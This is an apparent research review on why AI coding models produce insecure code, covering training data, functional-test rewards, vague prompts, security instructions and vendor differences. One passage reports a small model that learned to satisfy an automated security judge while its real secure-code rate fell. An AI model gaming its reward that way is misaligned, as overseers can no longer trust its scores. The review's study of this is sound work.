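| 51% | 51% | 51% | 100% |
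| 49% | 49% | 49% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 26% | 0% |

Imitation has no bias towards insecure code. Where most public code is safe, a low temperature makes the model's answers safer than the code it learned from. This simplified calculation assumes that the safe and insecure versions diverge at a single token and that each has only one form.

Blain and Noiseux ran every model at temperature 0. If imitation were the whole explanation, their 87% vulnerability rate for integer arithmetic would mean that the insecure pattern was the most common one for about 87% of those tasks, not that 87% of public code for such tasks is insecure.

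### How much public code is insecure

Several audits confirm that training collections contain vulnerable code. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, examined The Stack v2, a large public collection for training code models. They traced later changes to each file across nearly all public projects and looked for those whose description cited a CVE, an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities. In the cleaned version, 19,944 of 87 million files later had such a fix. That is only 0.02%, but the method misses any flaw that nobody reported or whose fix didn't cite the CVE.

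Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran the static analyser Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from an earlier version of The Stack. It flagged 4.98% of them, including roughly 1% for security problems. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from another public collection and got a security warning for 6%.

These are shares of all code, and most functions do nothing that affects security. Among the functions that do, the share with flaws could be much higher, which could explain why models fail on a quarter or more of security tasks. For example, if 1% of all functions have a security flaw, and only 1.4% do something where such a flaw could occur, then about 70% of the relevant functions are insecure. None of these audits measured how many functions are relevant, so they show that models train on some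 vulnerable code, but not that the insecure pattern is the usual one.

Smith doesn't make this measurement for Java either. Models did worst on Java in Veracode's tests, with pass rates below 30%. He reasons that Java's training data must contain many more vulnerabilities, because programmers were using the language on servers before they widely recognised flaws such as SQL injection. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) used Semgrep to scan human-written functions from open-source projects. They found security problems in 3.0% of the Java functions, 5.6% of the Python functions and 8.9% of the C functions. SQL injection, though, was somewhat more common in Java than in Python, with 5.4 findings per 1,000 functions against 4.0. The comparison is rough because Semgrep's rules differ between languages, but it gives little support to the idea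 that Java code is much worse overall.

### Does a model follow the usual pattern?

Early evidence on Codex fits the imitation account. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's paper on the model, reported that Codex models often chose insecure cryptographic settings, with no clear trend by model size. Larger models usually predict their training data better, but that doesn't make their code safer if the usual setting in that data is insecure.

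*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare and Nagappan, 2022) tested imitation more directly. The study collected places in C and C++ programs where a developer had introduced a vulnerability, and had Copilot write code for the same situation. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code about 33% of the time, reproduced the later fix about 25% of the time, and wrote something else the remaining 42% or so.

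The study concludes that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. This comparison favors Copilot because the test included only cases where the human had made a mistake. The human failure rate was therefore 100% by design, and almost any other programmer would have done better. Copilot was also more likely to write vulnerable code when the task involved an older vulnerability, which is more relevant to the training-data argument. Old code has had more time to spread through public projects, so imitation could explain this result, though older tasks may also differ in other ways.

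The evidence is mixed on whether models match the security of the surrounding code. In the Copilot study by Pearce and colleagues, completions nearly always matched the database function already in the file, whether it was safe or unsafe. *SoK* (2025) gave models either the vulnerable or the repaired version of 200 functions with known vulnerabilities, with the same instructions. Models that saw repaired code reproduced vulnerabilities no less often than models that saw the flawed code. Copilot was continuing a file, which is what pretraining teaches, while the models in *SoK* were following instructions. Matching the context may therefore be more typical of early completion models than of models with extensive post-training.

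### What happens when the training data changes

The best evidence for a causal link comes from experiments that change the training data and keep the model the same. Improta, Tufano and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Coder, a pretrained open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained one copy further on all 4.4 million functions and another on the same set without the functions that Semgrep flagged or couldn't parse. Each copy then wrote 551,641 new functions from descriptions and signatures. The researchers also tested the original model and checked whether all three could solve 164 ordinary programming problems.

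| Further training | Functions with any finding | Security findings | Ordinary problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.09% | about 5,150 | 39% |
| Full dataset | 5.85% | about 5,030 | 51% |
| Cleaned dataset | 2.16% | about 2,760 | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the share of flagged functions by more than half without making the model noticeably worse at programming. In one example, the model trained on the full dataset hashed a vehicle listing's number with MD5, while the model trained on the cleaned data used the stronger SHA-256.

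Security findings fell by about 45%, a smaller drop than in the headline figures. Those figures also count other problems Semgrep checks for, such as useless conditions and missing parentheses. About two-thirds of the findings that disappeared concerned maintainability.

That is still a large effect, given that only about 1% of the training functions had security findings. The copy trained on the full dataset produced about 0.9 security findings per 100 functions, close to the rate in its training data, as expected if the model imitates that data.

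Using Semgrep both to clean the training data and to grade the results weakens the experiment, because the second copy may have learned to avoid code that Semgrep flags while still writing flaws that Semgrep can't detect. The researchers checked 400 findings by hand and judged nearly 98% of them correct, but that check could not reveal flaws the scanner missed.

It is also unclear why more than half of the security findings remained. DeepSeek-Coder had already learned from two trillion tokens, mostly code, which the researchers did not clean. The remaining flaws could come from that training or from something other than data. Finding out would require cleaning the data before pretraining, which is far more expensive.

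Other experiments had similar results but were much smaller. Xia and Alalfi trained two copies of the CodeT5 model, one on the functions that Bandit had passed and one on all of them. When they asked for a function that checks whether a user exists in a database, the copy trained on everything built the query by inserting the name into a string, and the other used placeholders. They rightly call their evidence weak. They tested only five prompts, and most of the output was too broken to assess, including one function that repeated the same check dozens of times.

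Improta and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cotroneo and others that instead added vulnerable functions to the training data. Models trained on more vulnerable examples wrote more vulnerable code. The experiment was a simulated attack with fewer than 700 training functions, so it shows that vulnerable training data can have this effect but not how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

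He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code. They note that few studies change one property of the data while holding everything else constant, and that no one can reliably trace an output to its source when the training data is undisclosed.

### Human and AI code on the same tasks

If models simply imitated people, their code should be about as vulnerable as human code written for the same purpose. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori tested this in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) with 507,044 Python and Java functions from open-source projects. They gave each function's description to three AI models, then scanned the human original and the three AI versions with Semgrep. Their 2026 study added C, for a total of 787,562 functions. The table shows the share of functions with at least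 one security finding.

| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The rates are similar in C and fairly close in Python, but not in Java. Qwen's rate in C is low partly because 16% of its C functions were empty or too malformed for the scanner to read.

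AI-written functions were also about half as long as human ones, which raises their number of findings per line. In C, human code had about 8 security findings per 1,000 lines, while the three models' code had between 11 and 25. The researchers suggest that the AI versions leave out error handling, input checks and unusual cases. If so, the human functions do more, and comparing findings per function is a little unfair to them.

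Some weaknesses match the imitation account very well. In Python, Semgrep reported SQL injection 1,152 times in the human code and between 1,179 and 1,305 times in each model's code. Other weaknesses don't match at all. OS command injection, where a user's text can run as a system command, appeared 2,243 times in the human Python code and 13,419 times in the OpenAI model's.

The OpenAI model's count for command injection was six times the human count. Imitation can't produce a gap that large in the simple two-version example. A model that always picks the most likely option writes insecure code only for tasks where more than half of people do, so its overall rate can be at most twice the human rate. With many versions of each program, the gap could be larger, because the most common version could be insecure even if most people write one of several safe ones.

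The human sample may also differ from the models' training data, which includes tutorials and abandoned experiments as well as working projects. The human programmers could use other functions in their project, while each model was given only a description and a function signature. The gap is therefore evidence that the models weren't simply copying code like this sample, but it isn't evidence against training data as a cause.

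The models' code also shared a style. The 2026 study trained simple statistical predictors on each author's code and measured how well they predicted everyone else's. In all three languages, the AI models' code was closer to other AI models' code than to the human code. This supports a shared cause, but that cause must include something that moves models away from the average human programmer. A preference for the most likely option or similar post-training could do that.

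Whether AI code looks more or less secure than human code also depends on whose code it is compared with, so a claim that either is safer means little without a description of the human sample. The review *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports a comparison that found fewer vulnerabilities in AI-written code than in answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In a study by Chong and others that Livshits summarises, GPT-4o's C solutions to programming puzzles had 11.2% more security issues than human solutions.

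### Rewards for passing tests

Post-training offers a rival explanation that could also apply to every developer. Many developers reward models for code that passes functional tests, and those tests rarely include an attack. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a simple version of such a reward, along with one that includes security:

```
functional reward = tests passed / total tests
combined reward   = 0.6 × functional reward + 0.4 × security score
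```

Both versions of `find_user` pass the ordinary tests for Alice and Carol, so both get a functional reward of 1. Training on that reward does not favour the parameterised query. With the combined reward, the safe version would get 1.0, and the unsafe version would get 0.6 if its security score were zero.

A reward based only on functional tests could also make the code less secure. Secure code often has an extra step that can go wrong. For example, a check on file names might reject a legitimate file and fail a test. If safe answers passed the tests 90% of the time and unsafe ones 95%, training would slightly but repeatedly favour the unsafe ones. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls working but insecure code the "path of least resistance", although it traces the problem to pretraining data.

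Smith's article also contains evidence for this rival explanation. He says developers have put a lot of effort into correctness and less into security. He also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models passed at least 70% of Veracode's security tests, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason before answering, passed 52%. If the models share most of their pretraining data, the difference must come mainly from post-training or from the reasoning itself. Smith doesn't know the cause, but he suggests that OpenAI may have used secure examples or taught the models to weigh security.

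Models also seem able to recognize security flaws that they write into their own code. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review 89 model-written programs with proven vulnerabilities, and the models identified the problem in 70. This suggests that the models learned about these flaws in pretraining, even if they also learned to write them there. But the researchers don't describe a matching test on safe programs, and a model that called every program vulnerable would have received a perfect score on this one.

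*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) shows that rewards can change how secure a model's code is. It trained two small Qwen models with a reward that combined functional tests with a security score. When the security score came from a single automated judge, the smaller model's reward kept rising while its share of working, secure code on new tasks eventually fell. The model had apparently learned to satisfy the judge rather than to write safer code. All six security reward settings the paper compared included a security score, so they don't show the effect of functional rewards alone.

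A direct test would start with a model that has only been through pretraining, measure its vulnerability rate, and measure it again after training with functional rewards. Repeating this with a model pretrained on cleaned code would separate the two causes:

| Measurement | If public code is the main cause | If functional rewards are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability rate before post-training | Already high | Low |
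| Change after functional rewards | Little | Large rise |
| Rate with cleaned pretraining data and the same rewards | Low | Still high |

Codex, the model behind the original Copilot, relied almost entirely on pretraining, and Copilot's code was already often vulnerable. So models can produce insecure code without being rewarded for passing functional tests. Those rewards could still explain why the problem has lasted, or why some flaws have become more common. For instance, inefficient regular expressions were absent from GPT-4 Turbo's working code but common in GPT-5.2's, a change that old public code can't easily explain by itself.

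### Why similar data can produce different models

Models differ more in their security mistakes than similar training data would suggest. On CWEval, OpenAI's newest flagship avoids cross-site scripting, while Qwen's models fail at the maximum rate. In the comparison with human-written code, DeepSeek-Coder's Java functions had security findings more than three times as often as Qwen's.

One reply is that the training data may not be so similar, since developers choose and filter public code differently and may add private or AI-written code. This is plausible, but it weakens the fourth step of the argument, that developers train on overlapping collections of public code. It also makes the theory hard to test without access to the data, because any similarity between models can be attributed to overlapping data and any difference to filtering.

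The temperature example is a better reply. If 51% of one model's training examples for a task are insecure and 49% of another's are, the two models will produce insecure code at almost the same rate at temperature 1. If both always choose the most likely option, the first will always produce insecure code and the second never will. So small differences in training data can cause large differences in output when public code is split about evenly between secure and insecure examples. When public code is mostly one or the other, every model should make the same choice. This could explain why models agree on log injection and disagree on cross-site scripting, but post-training that teaches some safe habits and not others could also explain it.

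The data-cleaning experiments show that insecure training code can cause insecure output, at least in a small model that receives further training. For commercial models, the evidence is consistent with that cause but doesn't prove it. Public code plausibly explains a good part of the problem, because insecure output appeared before it became common to reward models for working code, and because some flaws occur at rates close to those of human programmers. But the large differences between models, and between GPT-5's reasoning and chat versions, are hard to explain without later training or reasoning.

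Researchers could test the theory on public code, without access to any company's data. They could collect a large sample of programs that write a visitor's text to a log and another of programs that put it on a web page, then count how many in each clean the text first. If imitation explains the models' mistakes, nearly all the logging programs should leave the line breaks in, while the web page programs should be much more evenly split between those that clean the text and those that don't.

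## How much is due to what the request leaves out?

Asking for secure code usually reduces the flaws in the answers but rarely eliminates them. In the experiments below, a plain instruction to write secure code prevented between almost none and about three-quarters of the failures, depending on the model and the tasks. Telling the model which flaw to avoid usually prevented more. Leaving security out of the request therefore explains part of the problem, and more of it for some models and weaknesses than for others.

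### One request, several acceptable programs

A request is underspecified when both secure and insecure programs satisfy it. Both versions of `find_user` do what the developer asked, so something other than the request determines which one the developer gets. It could be the patterns most common in the training data, the behaviour rewarded in post-training, the code already in the file, or the library call that is easiest to use.

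In a Java task from the test by Wu and colleagues, the description left room for a security flaw, but two models avoided it. The task was to rebuild a service that imports an archive of files. Models were told to parse each file as YAML, a text format for structured data, but not which parser to use. Kimi K3 used the library's default parser, which lets an uploaded file specify which Java classes the program loads. Its program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, working from the same description, chose a restricted parser and passed both sets.

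If the missing words were the whole cause, adding them should remove nearly all the failures. One way to measure this is the share of the functionality-security gap that an instruction closes:

```
share closed = (gap without instruction − gap with instruction) / gap without instruction
```

A share near 1 would mean that the models could already write secure code and only needed to be asked. A share near 0 could mean that the models can't write the secure version, or that the instruction is too vague, since "write secure code" doesn't specify which of several hundred weaknesses matters for the task.

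### Asking for secure code

Blain and Noiseux found the smallest effect. They reran their 50-prompt pilot with an added security instruction, which told the five models to apply best practices, guard against integer overflow and produce production-ready code. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, GPT-4o by 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't change, and Llama 3.3 got worse by 2 points, or one program.

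Blain and Noiseux's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that training makes insecure patterns too ingrained for instructions to correct. The five models they tested are now old, and the prompts cover only five categories of weakness. Authentication and cryptography improved modestly, while memory allocation hardly changed even though the instruction explicitly mentioned overflow. But the typical flaw in that category is an unguarded `malloc` expression, and the guard may be missing from some answers because it seemed unnecessary on a 64-bit computer. The two researchers also sell a detection tool, so they benefit from the conclusion that instructions don't work.

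*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on CWEval. Six open-weight models answered each task ten times under three conditions: the task alone, an added instruction to write secure code, and an added description of the weaknesses likely to arise. The table shows the functionality-security gap at ten attempts, in percentage points.

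| Model | Task alone | "Write secure code" | Likely weaknesses described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32 | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35 | 24 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36 | 28 | 13 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 34 | 17 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 22 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29 | 12 | 4 |
| Average | 31 | 19 | 9 |

The plain instruction closed about 40% of the average gap, but the effect varied widely between models. Gemma 3 4B solved no more tasks securely than before, and its gap narrowed only because it solved fewer tasks overall. The instruction closed 73% of the gap for Qwen 3.6 27B. The two models that responded most are both the largest and the newest, so either size or age could be the reason. This may help explain why Blain and Noiseux saw so little change in older models. With one attempt instead of ten, failures would be more common.

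The same researchers tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on a collection of requests called CyberNative. Adding a plain security instruction raised the share of answers judged safe from 21.8% to 84.3%. However, some of the requests explicitly ask for unsafe code, such as copying a long string into a ten-character space with a C function that doesn't check the length. The result therefore partly shows that an instruction can override an unsafe request, not that it can supply a security requirement that the request left out. A small language model judged the answers without running the code, and it agreed with human labels on 84% of 142 generated Python programs.

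Coding agents seem to respond less to reminders, since a one-sentence reminder closed 8% to 36% of the gap for the four agents that Wu and colleagues tested.

### Naming the risk

In the more specific condition of the experiment by Xu and colleagues, one model reads the task and lists weaknesses that could plausibly arise, without seeing any code or the benchmark's answers. A program looks these up in the CWE catalogue and adds the official descriptions and advice to the request. The tested model then writes its code from this expanded request. On CWEval, this closed about 70% of the average gap.

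A longer prompt full of security terms might have had the same effect regardless of its meaning. To test this, the researchers ran four open models on CyberNative in three programming languages and varied what they added to the request.

| Added to the request | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|
| An instruction to write secure code | 33.9% |
| Weaknesses picked at random from the catalogue | 44.2% |
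| Only the names of the likely weaknesses | 88.0% |
| Names, descriptions and advice | 91.2% |

Relevance matters more than the amount of security text. The share of safe code peaked when the prompt listed three to five weaknesses, and it fell below 40% for C++ when the prompt listed 100. A developer who pastes a complete security checklist into every request may therefore benefit less than one who includes a few well-chosen lines.

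Models can write insecure code even when the prompt names the weakness to avoid. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) told recent models, including some from the GPT-5 series, to write secure production code and described the weakness being tested. Semgrep still flagged 23% of the programs, and 12.7% of all programs were flagged but passed their functional tests. These rates are higher than a developer should expect from everyday Python requests, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already led to flagged code. But that selection can't explain why the models still produced the weakness after a direct warning.

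Better wording helped further. Over several rounds, an automatic search by Einstein and colleagues tried out a general instruction, showed GPT-5.4 which lines Semgrep had flagged, and had it rewrite the instruction. The best versions cut the flagged share by up to 48% without changing the models. The search used Semgrep both to guide the rewriting and to grade the result, so some of that gain may come from avoiding code that Semgrep recognises.

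A specific warning also works better when the repair is simple. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) gave models hints about the weakness to avoid. Precise hints worked well where a small local edit is enough, as with command injection and cross-site scripting, particularly for stronger models. They often failed to prevent flaws in path handling, certificate checks and access control. Imprecise hints sometimes made weaker models' code less secure. Many models fail badly on cross-site scripting by default, but at least some of them can evidently write the safe version when the request points to the problem.

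*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises three other studies that report larger gains. In one, telling GPT models to act as a security-aware developer reduced vulnerabilities by up to 56%. In another, instructions tailored to the weakness achieved up to 77%, and in the third, combining tailored advice with general and language-specific rules achieved 94.5%. The "up to" figures are best cases, so they are a poor guide to what a typical developer would gain. As in the other experiments, though, specific guidance worked better than a general request.

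### What security instructions cost

On CWEval, security instructions made code safer while breaking little of it. The models in the study by Xu and colleagues wrote working code for 81.1% of tasks with no security instruction, 80.8% with a plain one and 78.9% when the likely weaknesses were described. The share of tasks with code that was both working and secure rose from 49.7% to 61.9% and then 69.6%.

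Describing the weaknesses in the request broke more programs when Gemma 4 31B had to write complete web back ends. The share of programs that worked fell from 65.9% to 62.0%, while the share that worked and resisted attack rose from 33.8% to 42.2%. Most of the gain came from Go, where the share of working, secure programs rose 20 points and the share that worked did not fall. In JavaScript, the share that worked fell 8 points, and the share that was also secure rose only 1 point. A developer could reasonably leave out the descriptions for JavaScript, although many of the programs that stopped working were probably vulnerable anyway.

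### Recognising a flaw and writing it anyway

When Blain and Noiseux had models review their own programs, the models recognised 78.7% of the flaws. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o caught 12 of 18. The researchers call this an asymmetry between generation and review, and compare the 78.7% with their 55.8% vulnerability rate. The two figures come from different prompts and partly different models. The 78.7% also covers only programs already known to be vulnerable, so the two together don't measure how often a model writes a flaw that it could have caught.

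Some of that success may come from indiscriminate flagging, since Llama 3.3, one of the five reviewers, flagged every safe program in the test by Dai and colleagues. The experiment with bare names is better evidence that models have the relevant knowledge. The name "out-of-bounds write" doesn't describe the remedy, so a model that responds with correct bounds checks must have learned the remedy in training.

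A request for a security review is itself a security instruction, which makes the contrast between writing and reviewing less paradoxical. In both cases, the model does better when the prompt mentions security, and better still when it is given the flawed code.

If models often have the knowledge but don't apply it, teaching them more about vulnerabilities may be less useful than getting them to use what they already know. Developers could try this in post-training or by having a model list a task's risks before it writes code, though the second approach has limits. When Xu and colleagues had each model criticise and repair its own draft, only 54.9% of answers were safe, compared with 91.2% when it received a list of likely risks first. Some of that difference may come from which model made the list. In their comparison of model sizes, Gemma 4 31B listed the risks for every model, including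 much smaller ones. A small model may know how to prevent a flaw but be poor at predicting which flaws are likely.

### When the request is vague about the function too

A request can leave out details of the task as well as security. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote 165 Python tasks at four levels of detail, without mentioning security at any level. The most detailed level reads like an experienced engineer's specification, and the vaguest like a beginner's request, with gaps and some contradictions. Ten models wrote code for these tasks, and an automated reviewer checked each working program against an expert checklist. The table shows the share of programs found vulnerable for five of the eight groups of weaknesses.

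| Weakness group | Full detail | Some gaps | Many gaps | Vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and unusual cases | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as cryptography | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Injection | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Arithmetic | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

Vaguer prompts more than tripled the rate of access control flaws but made no clear difference to injection flaws. This is probably because a detailed description of a function often includes security rules that aren't labelled as such. The fuller prompts, unlike the vaguer ones, include instructions for checking inputs and handling errors. But a description of what a user search should return, however complete, doesn't specify how to build the database query. Wang and colleagues suggest that clear instructions may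 even steer a model towards the most direct construction, such as joining strings.

The steepest rises may partly reflect confusion, because the vaguest prompts contain contradictions as well as omissions. According to a note in the paper, the figures for agreement between the people who audited the prompts are also placeholders, so the quality of that audit is uncertain. The flat injection rate is harder to attribute to these problems, and it means that a more thorough functional request won't by itself prevent SQL injection.

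### The easiest call in each language

When a request leaves security details out, whether the code is secure often depends on the programming language. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared the same weaknesses across languages, pooling all 32 models, and found large differences. In one task, a program has to check a signed token, a piece of text that a server issues as proof of identity and signs with a secret key. Among working programs, 73% of those in Go and 71% of those in C were insecure, but only 4% of those in Python.

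The insecure programs did verify the signature with the key, but they accepted any HMAC algorithm (HMAC is a family of methods for signing with a secret key) instead of only the expected one. Python's library raises an error unless the caller names the permitted algorithms, so almost every Python program contained this argument:

```python
algorithms=["HS256"]
```

An attacker without the key would still struggle to forge a token under any of those algorithms, so the failures in Go and C may be less serious than the rate makes them seem. Even so, the same models, given the same kind of request, nearly always included the precaution when the code wouldn't run without it.

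When loading untrusted YAML, 80% of Python answers were insecure, against 0% of JavaScript answers, because the Python prompt imports the unsafe loader. About one Python answer in five called `yaml.safe_load` instead, and all of those were secure. JavaScript did worse on eval injection. Python programs usually analysed a visitor's formula with the language's built-in parser, but JavaScript has no such parser in its standard library, and most JavaScript programs ran the formula as code.

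These cases support the view of Santos de Moura and colleagues that models use the shortest solution available, secure or not. Unpacking an archive, which risks path traversal through crafted file names, illustrates this. In C and C++, the prompt included an example of extraction without a check, and the models copied it. In Python, they called a ready-made function without its safety filter. In Go, they had neither an example nor a ready-made function, so they had to write the extraction themselves, and most added a check.

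Qwen failed on cross-site scripting even in languages where escaping takes a single call, so making a precaution easy isn't always enough. The signature result suggests that making it compulsory works better. The exact percentages come from very few tasks, but the inspected code clearly shows how the library or the prompt led to the result.

These language effects are also relevant to whether the failure is systemic, because a risky default in a popular library affects every vendor's models, although no vendor put it there. The library's maintainers could fix it for all those models at once by making the safe call the default. Developers can get some of the same benefit by following Santos de Moura and colleagues' recommendation to include a safe loader or a validation function in the prompt.

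### Programmers who weren't told either

Human programmers also leave out security when nobody asks for it. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) had 20 computer science students write the registration code for a social network. They told half to store the passwords securely and said nothing about it to the others, none of whom stored them securely. In a 2018 extension with 40 students, 2 of the 20 who weren't told to store passwords securely attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who were told.

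Many of the students said afterwards that they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working for a company. Naiakshina and colleagues tested that claim in 2019 by hiring freelance programmers online for a similar job. The freelancers didn't store passwords securely either unless the client asked, and some of those who tried used outdated methods.

Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, found much the same in an AI model. Claude Opus 4.8 built six web applications twice, from prompts that were identical except for a list of general security requirements at the end of one. The list included storing passwords only as salted hashes, a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. Without the list, three of the six applications stored passwords as plain text. With it, none did, and confirmed flaws fell from 51 to 24 in total. All 13 flaws that Andročec rated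 high or critical were in the applications built without the list. The model built each version only once and a single person rated the flaws, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

This list named concrete measures, although it wasn't tailored to the particular application. That is probably why it worked better than Blain and Noiseux's instruction, which mostly asked for good practice.

### Whose omission is it?

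Wang and colleagues treat a prompt as a requirements specification and see better prompts as a main remedy. They have a point, because some security decisions depend on facts that only the person asking has. A model can't tell from "show the customer's record" whether support staff should see the payment details. The results from Wu and colleagues fit this view. Across six agents, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was both working and secure. The rate was only 2% for tasks where the program had to refuse certain network destinations and under 1% for tasks where it had to withhold certain data, and the task descriptions never stated those rules.

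The weakness of this position is that many people don't know which security requirements to specify. Jha and colleagues point out that people with little programming knowledge now build whole applications by conversation and may struggle to identify the vulnerabilities in them. Someone who has never heard of SQL injection, for example, can't ask for code that prevents it. Xu and colleagues argue that a coding assistant shouldn't assume the user understands the security consequences of a request, and should keep the intended behaviour while replacing the dangerous parts.

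It also matters whether a request that leaves out security is really ambiguous about it. Hardly anyone who understood both versions of `find_user` would choose the one that lets a stranger read the whole table. The safe version does everything requested and has no drawbacks, so safety is an implied requirement. So are hashing passwords and escaping text on a web page, which are part of the programmer's job and shouldn't have to be listed by the client.

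The password studies show that real programmers also fail to infer these requirements, so an insecure default isn't peculiar to AI. It is still fair to expect a model to infer them, because clients are entitled to more than those programmers delivered. The client's failure to mention hashing doesn't excuse the freelancers who stored passwords in plain text. Comparing a model with the average programmer therefore sets a low standard.

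Responsibility therefore depends on the type of weakness. Whoever writes the code, human or model, is responsible for standard precautions that have one sensible answer. The person asking has to supply the rules about who may see or do what, but a good programmer would notice that they were missing and ask. These experiments provide little evidence about whether models would do the same, because most allowed only one request and one answer, and Wu and colleagues switched off the tools that let an agent ask a person questions.

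## What can one developer change, and what does a model-specific failure look like?

A developer can raise or lower how often its models write insecure code by default. Further training has raised the share of small models' answers that were secure from about 60% to 90%, and other training has made models' code less secure. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to score well above their competitors on a test that gave every model the same requests, which asked for neither secure nor insecure code.

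### OpenAI's lead in October 2025

Veracode (2025) ran its 80-task test on the newest models that October.

| Model | Security pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 59% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 55% |
| GPT-5-chat (OpenAI) | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Qwen3 Coder (Alibaba) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 49% |

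GPT-5 passed about nine more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the two were equally secure, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. GPT-5 led the models with pass rates near 50% by about 16 tasks, a gap that would occur by chance only about one time in 100.

Public training code and vague requests affect every developer, so OpenAI must have done something differently. Anthropic had caught up a year later, so whatever OpenAI did was within reach of other developers.

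### Reasoning or training

Veracode thinks reasoning works like an internal code review, in which the model considers several implementations and discards the insecure ones. Like Smith, it also suspects that OpenAI trained its models for security. GPT-5-chat, which does not reason, scored low, but this fits either explanation because OpenAI may also have trained it differently.

Reasoning alone is probably not enough. Google and xAI also market Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 as reasoning models, yet both scored below 60%. GPT-5.2 did well on CWEval even with its reasoning switched off.

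A cleaner test is to switch reasoning on and off in one model. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did this for cloud configuration files, the code that sets up servers, storage and access rules. Three scanners checked the files, and Shaw measured security findings per declared resource. On simple tasks, Anthropic's extended thinking setting reduced Claude Opus 4.6's findings by 13.2%. Telling the model to think step by step made no clear difference, and neither did raising GPT-5's reasoning effort to high. Findings differed more between vendors than between reasoning modes.

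If reasoning reduced GPT-5-chat's failures by the same 13%, its failure rate would fall from 48% to 42%, still far above GPT-5's 30%. But Claude did little reasoning in Shaw's test, using a median of 29 reasoning tokens in the simple tasks, so longer reasoning might have helped more. Anthropic's software also requires a higher temperature when extended thinking is on, so reasoning wasn't the only thing that changed.

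Reasoning can't help if the model overlooks the flaw or doesn't act on its conclusions. *SecReason* (2026) found that, depending on the model, 17% to 67% of the reasoning behind working but insecure answers on CWEval contained security terms. In *Decalage* (2026), a security instruction more than doubled the share of four small models' reasoning that dealt with input checks, resource handling and threats, but the code often lacked the checks described in the reasoning.

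Veracode also suggests that OpenAI's models learned secure coding from practice at hacking. OpenAI reports its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model finds and exploits vulnerabilities, while many other developers train their models to refuse such work. Veracode's later results weaken this idea. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the capture-the-flag score rose from 88.1% to 96.7% and the score on ExploitBench, another hacking test, rose from 47.9% to 73.5%, but the secure coding score rose by only two points.

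The most plausible explanation is that reasoning gives a model a chance to catch flaws, and that OpenAI's training made its models more likely to check for them. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about its training to confirm this, but experiments on open models show that such training can work.

### How security training works

He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, introduced SafeCoder. It adds security examples to the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions:

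1. Search public projects for changes that fixed a vulnerability. A keyword filter reduced 145 million changes to about 150,000, and CodeQL confirmed 1,211 fixes. After balancing these and adding an older dataset, the researchers had 1,268 examples covering 25 weaknesses.
2. Have GPT-4 write a request that both the vulnerable and the repaired version satisfy, without mentioning security.
3. Mark the tokens that differ between the two versions.
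4. Train the model to make the marked tokens more likely in the repaired version and less likely in the vulnerable one, while continuing its ordinary instruction training.

One example asks for a function that generates an RSA encryption key. The vulnerable version makes a key of 1,024 bits, and the repaired version makes one of 2,048 bits, the recommended minimum. Only that number differs, so training concentrates on it. For each marked token, the training program calculates a loss, a measure of error that it then tries to reduce:

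```
repaired version:    loss = −log P(marked token)
vulnerable version:  loss = −log(1 − P(marked token))
```

Suppose each number is one token, and the model gives 1024 a probability of 0.7 and 2048 a probability of 0.3. Both losses are then about 1.2. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, both losses fall to about 0.1.

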